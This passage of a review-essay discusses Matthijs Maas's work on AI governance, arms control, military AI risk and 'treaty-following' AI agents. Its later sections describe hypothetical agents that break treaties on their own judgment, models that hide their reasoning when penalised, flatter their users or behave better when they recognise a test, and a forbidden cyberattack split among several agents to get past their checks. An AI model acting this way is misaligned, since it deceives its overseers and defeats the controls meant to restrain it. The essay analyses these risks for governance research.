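The third lens is regime complexity, a condition in which several international institutions with overlapping mandates govern one issue with no clear hierarchy among them. Maas proposes to analyse it in five steps:

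1. Examine where a new regime would come from and whether it is politically viable.
2. Map the institutions that already exist.
3. Track whether they are fragmenting further or growing together.
4. Assess what this does to their effectiveness and legitimacy.
5. Choose strategies to make the whole more effective, resilient and coherent.

Many international initiatives on AI already exist. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the European Union and the Council of Europe completed binding instruments in 2024. A new UN scientific panel first met in July 2026. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. Under Maas's fourth step, this uneven membership is a problem of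 legitimacy, and adding another group of rich countries would not fix it.

Maas considers a plural system the most realistic prospect and defends it as more flexible, since institutions can try different approaches and learn from one another. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also predicted several institutions rather than one. The prediction has held up so far, but its accuracy doesn't show that fragmentation works well. Chesterman finds the optimism about a plural system excessive at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest.

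### What the reviewers objected to

Rayón-Viña, who teaches at the University of Oviedo, admires how the lenses fit together but doubts that many public administrations could use them. Administrations would need analysts who understand both the technology and its social effects, as well as departments that coordinate, and many have neither. Maas suggests that networks of recognised experts could help, but Rayón-Viña notes that he does not explain in detail who would fund or oversee them. Maas also says little about why those who profit from opacity would accept restraint.

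Rayón-Viña also finds the book too long. Its opening chapters mostly describe AI and the case for governing it, and it doesn't fully develop the three lenses until chapter 4, so it reads like two projects in one volume. The complaint is fair, since Maas hopes policymakers will use the book.

Chesterman's main objection is to the word "we", which he counts more than 400 times. Maas writes about what "we" should do, but states, international bodies and companies have different powers and often little reason to use them for a common purpose. Chesterman also thinks the book gives far too little weight to private firms. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Maas acknowledges a "strong private sector dynamic" but discusses corporate capture of regulators only briefly. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to making their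 technology laws comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

The book also covers countries unevenly. By Chesterman's count, it gives the Global South one substantive paragraph and China a few pages, though he concedes that his own review has the same gap. This matters in a book about global institutions because a regime needs the cooperation of states that had little part in designing it.

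Maas anticipated some of these criticisms at the end of 2025, months before either review appeared, when he published an interview with himself in his newsletter and asked whether international governance was realistic at all. He answered that a regime can be effective without being a comprehensive worldwide treaty, that political conditions for governing technology have often shifted suddenly, and that many of the book's lessons also apply to domestic law. He conceded in a footnote that the book leaves many questions unanswered. In the book, he warns that he won't offer simple, definitive policy blueprints, and he declines to discuss what values AI regimes should serve, since these may change. He thus answers critics who expected a finished plan, but is less helpful to those who want to know which governments or companies would carry it out.

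### Design without power

Maas and Chesterman agree that fragmentation will persist, but they disagree about how much good institutional design matters if those with power do not want the institution.

Cihon and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that the problem might be geopolitical rather than structural. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO are powerful central institutions, but they had American support from the start and may simply have expressed American power. States that lead in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have mostly opposed new rules on them. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement adapted its design to accommodate a reluctant United States, which helped persuade it to join but did not prevent it from later withdrawing.

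Governments can constrain the companies, as American controls on advanced chips show. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained system, but the next administration chose not to enforce the rule, though it had the legal means to do so.

The best argument for Maas's approach starts from Chesterman's own observation that major new global institutions usually follow a crisis, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. If so, governments may suddenly want an AI institution and have little time to design it. Maas noted in his 2024 talk that states in this position tend to copy organisations they already know. The copy may then take decades to improve. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took about ten years to assume a leading role in nonproliferation and did not gain much stronger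 verification powers until 1997. Work done before a crisis could save some of that time.

This justifies preparing designs, but it doesn't make anyone want them. The framework convention is more useful here than the book as its reviewers describe it, because Villalobos and Maas at least offered states something in return for compliance. They had less to offer companies, which would have to be regulated through the states where they operate. One of these is the United States, where changes of government have already undone the country's commitments more than once.

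## Arms control, restraint and AI agents that follow treaties

A well-designed institution is little use if governments won't give up a technology they want. Maas has argued since 2018 that they sometimes do, and more recently that AI could help them keep their promises.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Maas began with nuclear arms control, the comparison he knew best. In *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (2018) and a longer article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he asked whether arms control could work for military AI, when many observers expected an arms race. The longer article contains two encouraging lessons: norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states have built institutions around them, and organised groups of experts can get arms control started.

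In it, Maas also argued that many military uses of AI will stay prone to normal accidents, so he doubted that promises of "meaningful human control" would make them safe. He had already argued in a 2018 conference paper, which went beyond the military, that even narrow AI systems are prone to "normal AI accidents".

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, noted that some analysts find the nuclear comparison a useful guide to competition over AI, while others think it distracts from what is new about the technology. Several nuclear treaties have also collapsed in recent years. The lesson about accidents probably applies best to AI, since it depends only on how complex and tightly connected a system is. Nuclear treaties also benefited from the scarcity of nuclear materials, which inspectors could count.

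### Drone swarms and nuclear command

At Cambridge, Maas studied which military uses of AI could cause a global catastrophe, working with Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke. They wrote *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* in 2022 and published it in 2023. They set the threshold for such a catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions, within a period of minutes to several years.

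They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it soon. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had suggested that small killer drones might cost only $100 each. If half failed, an attack causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones, or $20 million, and delivery might bring the total to $40 million. A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, so states that already have nuclear weapons would gain little. Production was another limit. A 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only 2,000 over the following decade.

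This half of the study is weaker because its production figures predate the full-scale war in Ukraine. Maas and colleagues also conceded that a state preparing to fight an equally strong opponent could build far more drones.

They were more worried about nuclear weapons, and described six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

1. A state lets AI authorise launches or choose targets.
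2. AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders expect it to, and they decide in a hurry.
3. AI fails in a system that nuclear forces rely on, such as an electrical grid.
4. Disinformation made with AI misleads the people who have to decide.
5. Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command systems.
6. AI helps a state find its rival's submarines, which makes a first strike more tempting.

The first danger is the most familiar, and the Soviet Union came close to it with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if contact with Moscow was lost. But few governments seemed interested in automating a launch, and a promise never to do so would leave the other five dangers in place.

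Maas and colleagues concluded that most military AI would not cause a global catastrophe by itself, and that the serious danger came from combining it with existing nuclear arsenals. They asked whether the taboo on using nuclear weapons could develop into a "nuclear-AI taboo". They gave no probabilities, so a government could use their analysis to look for weak points but not to rank them. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, also considers AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

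### Technologies that states gave up

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Maas considered whether states can refrain from uses of AI that are too dangerous, and argued that they have held back from other dangerous technologies more often than people think. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

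Maas thought people underestimate states' restraint because they remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, while cancelled projects get little attention. When historians do find a cancelled project, they may assume that it would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have pursued it. That is sometimes true, but Maas argued that in other cases officials worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

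Some of Maas's cases do not show a government holding back because a technology was dangerous. For example, Soviet officials stopped an early version of the internet, and conflicts of interest among the elite ended French hovertrains. Maas also listed the early electric car, which he said lost out partly because drivers thought petrol engines were more masculine, but the limits of batteries explain this at least as well. He later said in a forum comment that he had collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

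The bigger problem is that a list of cases where states held back can't show how often they do. To show that, Maas would also need to count the dangerous technologies that states pursued. The essay does refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a promising weapon, and it shows that bureaucrats, budgets and domestic law can stop one without a treaty.

Maas was cautious about applying the history of abandoned technologies to AI. Those technologies often needed years of investment before they earned anything, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, whereas AI is profitable while still being developed and has many developers. He called restraint a backup strategy and left open whether it would be desirable.

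According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and can make it work. States are more inclined to limit a weapon that seems horrible or destabilising relative to its military value. This makes autonomous weapons a hard case, because many people find them repugnant but armies find them useful.

The UN talks on these weapons show the difficulty. According to Maas and colleagues, the debate has mostly been about whether the weapons can comply with the laws of war, not how many people they could kill. Governments have also disagreed for years about whether to make any rules legally binding, which the United States and Russia have resisted.

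The talks only weakly support Maas's argument. States have been willing to discuss limits on weapons that armies already have, but that doesn't mean they will accept those limits, and the talks may produce only a non-binding text.

### From law-following to treaty-following AI

Even with a binding treaty, each government would worry that the others were cheating. To reassure them, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) proposed in *Treaty-Following AI* that states deploy AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. States would design these agents to obey their users except where that would breach a designated treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi call the treaty text and its supporting institutions an AI-guiding treaty. In 2019 Maas had thought an "automated international law" unlikely, but in this paper he proposed that states automate their own compliance.

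The idea of AI agents that follow treaties comes from law-following AI, which Cullen O'Keefe and others developed for domestic law. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Maas co-wrote, summarises a meeting in Cambridge of more than forty scholars. Participants disagreed about whether lawsuits could restrain companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's agents less than its human officials. An official may fear prison or disgrace, or have a conscience, but an agent designed only to please its user has none of these reasons to refuse.

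Maas and Olasunkanmi saw two main problems between states that such agents might solve. The first is monitoring. To check that a rival isn't ordering its agents to break a treaty, a state may need to see so much of the rival's systems that it learns military secrets. Similar conflicts between transparency and security have blocked arms control before. If the agents refuse forbidden orders, inspectors might need to see less.

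The second is loopholes. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without orders because it judges that the breach would help. Maas and Olasunkanmi call such agents "henchmen". They don't leak to the press or worry about foreign sanctions. Other states couldn't easily tell whether an official had ordered the breach and might assume that one had, so even an honest government would have trouble proving its good faith.

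### A hypothetical order to attack a power grid

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that researchers in both AI safety and military ethics have underestimated the catastrophic risks from these hypothetical agents.

Suppose State A and State B agree in a treaty not to attack the power grids listed in its annex, and both make their government's AI agents follow the treaty. During a crisis, an officer in State A orders one of its agents to shut down a listed grid in State B.

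Before acting, the agent writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought. It looks for treaty provisions that the order might breach and finds the ban on attacking listed grids. It then considers how to interpret the ban, which needs little interpretation in this case. The agent refuses the order and may suggest a lawful alternative.

The officer tries again and orders the agent to disable a company that maintains the grid's control software. The company isn't on the list, so the agent has to interpret the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi would have it start from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified the convention, but the convention's rules on interpretation are also customary law and apply to all states. The table shows what these rules would mean for the agent.

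| Vienna Convention rule | What the agent consults | Question about the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning, in light of the treaty's object and purpose | The text and its stated aims | Is disabling the company an "attack" on the grid? |
| Context | Preamble, annexes and related agreements | Does the annex include control systems? |
| Later agreements and practice | Authenticated records of what the parties did | Have both states treated suppliers as protected? |
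| Other relevant rules | International law that binds both states | Do the laws of war protect the company? |
| Supplementary means, if the meaning is still unclear or absurd | Records of the negotiations | Did the negotiators discuss suppliers? |

If the treaty's stated purpose is to keep civilians supplied with electricity, the agent has good reason to read the ban broadly. It estimates how likely the operation is to breach the treaty and compares this with the legal risk the treaty allows. If the limit is 10 per cent and the agent's estimate is 40 per cent, it again refuses.

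The two governments could make this easier. The Vienna Convention lets parties give terms a special meaning, so they could define "attack" in detail. They could also write rules for individual substations and cables, because an agent can search very long documents. They could set up a tribunal for anything they failed to foresee, and it might rule on hypothetical cases in advance. But long treaties are harder to negotiate and can contain contradictions.

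The officer could also divide the job among several agents. One maps the company's network, another writes the code and a third delivers it. Each might judge its own part lawful, even if all three can see that the whole operation is not. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge this problem but don't solve it.

### Who answers for the agent?

If the agent attacks the grid anyway, State B will want to hold State A responsible. It is uncertain whether present law allows this, because the rules on state responsibility assume that people act for the state. In its commentary on those rules, the UN's International Law Commission requires "some action or omission" by people before conduct can count as the state's own. Maas and Olasunkanmi stress the word "some" and argue that it may be enough for people to deploy the agent and give it instructions.

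They offer several ways to attribute the agent's acts to State A. The agent depends completely on the state's computers and acts on its instructions, and the state can switch it off. State A could also adopt the agent's conduct as its own, perhaps in the treaty itself. A treaty clause saying so would be safest, since the other arguments stretch rules written for humans.

Maas and Olasunkanmi reject making the agent a legal person. International law generally doesn't treat even companies as persons, and a separate legal identity would let State A blame the agent instead. An agent might also exploit an unclear status by reasoning that the treaty doesn't bind it, because it never signed the treaty and doesn't act for a state that did.

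In treaty-following AI, only the states have duties, which avoids a dispute that divided the Cambridge workshop. O'Keefe and his co-authors had proposed making law-following agents "legal actors" with duties but no rights. Some participants feared that this would draw attention away from developers. Others thought that a court couldn't fairly decide whether an agent had broken a duty without giving it some rights, such as a right to counsel.

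### Can models interpret treaties reliably?

By 2025 AI systems were good at legal exercises. O'Keefe and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. In the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, researchers anonymously submitted arguments written by AI. Judges gave them average to superior marks, and sometimes nearly perfect ones, but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

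A model can also give a good answer after using a bad method. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models about customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the correct method for finding such rules. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached their answers, the models turned out to have relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups instead of evidence from states.

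A treaty-following agent might go wrong in the same way. It might also favour its own government, since training on human approval can teach models to tell users what they want to hear. Developers can't simply punish bad reasoning in the chain of thought, because in experiments models learned to hide it. An adversary could also corrupt the sources the agent relies on. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts, published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. A similar campaign could fake evidence of how states interpret a treaty.

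Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the parties could test the agents on many cases until both accept the results, even if nobody knows exactly how the agents reach them. People trust human judges on similar grounds, since nobody can read a judge's mind. But people have reason to think that judges understand legal concepts much as the drafters did, and Maas and Olasunkanmi admit that people can't assume this of a machine. An agent might also recognise a test and behave better during it.

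In December 2025 they thought AI agents were still too brittle to use in this way. Models have improved quickly since, so their legal skill will probably be a smaller obstacle than their honesty under pressure.

Some treaties are also harder to apply than others. The laws of war require commanders to weigh civilian harm against "military advantage", a test that O'Keefe and colleagues note is difficult to express as a formal rule. A weapon that applies it too loosely will kill civilians, and one that applies it too strictly may fail to defend its own side's troops. The list of power grids is much easier to apply, and a first treaty of this kind should probably be just as specific.

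In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object to the whole approach. They argue that a language model predicts text and doesn't weigh legal risk as a judge would, so relying on its written reasoning to control its actions is "merely advanced prompt engineering". They would instead use access controls and sandboxing, which stop an agent from reaching forbidden systems regardless of what it writes.

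Osmond and Jego are right about the listed grids. If State A blocks its agent from connecting to them, it doesn't have to rely on the agent reasoning well. But someone has to interpret the treaty to decide whether the software company counts before an engineer knows what to block. They also overstate the claim made by Maas and Olasunkanmi, who describe the treaty as a technical constraint on the agent and say that a chain of thought may not be the best way to apply it. States could use both methods, but neither alone would reassure State B, since State A controls both its access settings and its agents.

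### Can rivals check which agent is running?

State B has to know that the agent it tested is the one State A uses, and that nobody has altered it since. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that inspectors could compare a model's weights with an approved copy, or check a data centre's energy use for signs of hidden computation. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgements.

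These checks bring back part of the problem the proposal was meant to solve. A state that won't let inspectors read its agents' orders may not let them into its military data centres either. Inspecting a model might still be less intrusive than watching everything it does, and companies have let foreign governments examine their source code in secure facilities. But no one has shown that rival armies would accept such inspections for their most sensitive systems.

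State A could also pass every inspection and run a second, unbound agent elsewhere. Maas and Olasunkanmi list this among the unsolved problems, but argue that a state would struggle to cheat on a large scale because large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, spies and anyone who monitors the electricity supply. This offers less protection to the power grid, since a single attack may not need a large data centre. State A could also use a private company's agent and deny any connection, or give the job to human hackers.

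So the proposal can't stop a government determined to cheat. It could still help two governments that mostly want to comply but fear accidents, rogue officers and overzealous agents. It would also make cheating more deliberate, because State A would have to build and hide a separate system. If State B found that system, State A could hardly claim that the agent had acted on its own.

How much this helps depends on what the treaty covers. If State A has promised State B a regular share of the benefits of AI, State B will soon notice when the transfers stop. If both have promised not to automate AI research on their government networks, a breach could go unnoticed for much longer. An attack on the grid would be obvious at once, but State B might never prove that an AI agent carried it out, or whose agent it was.
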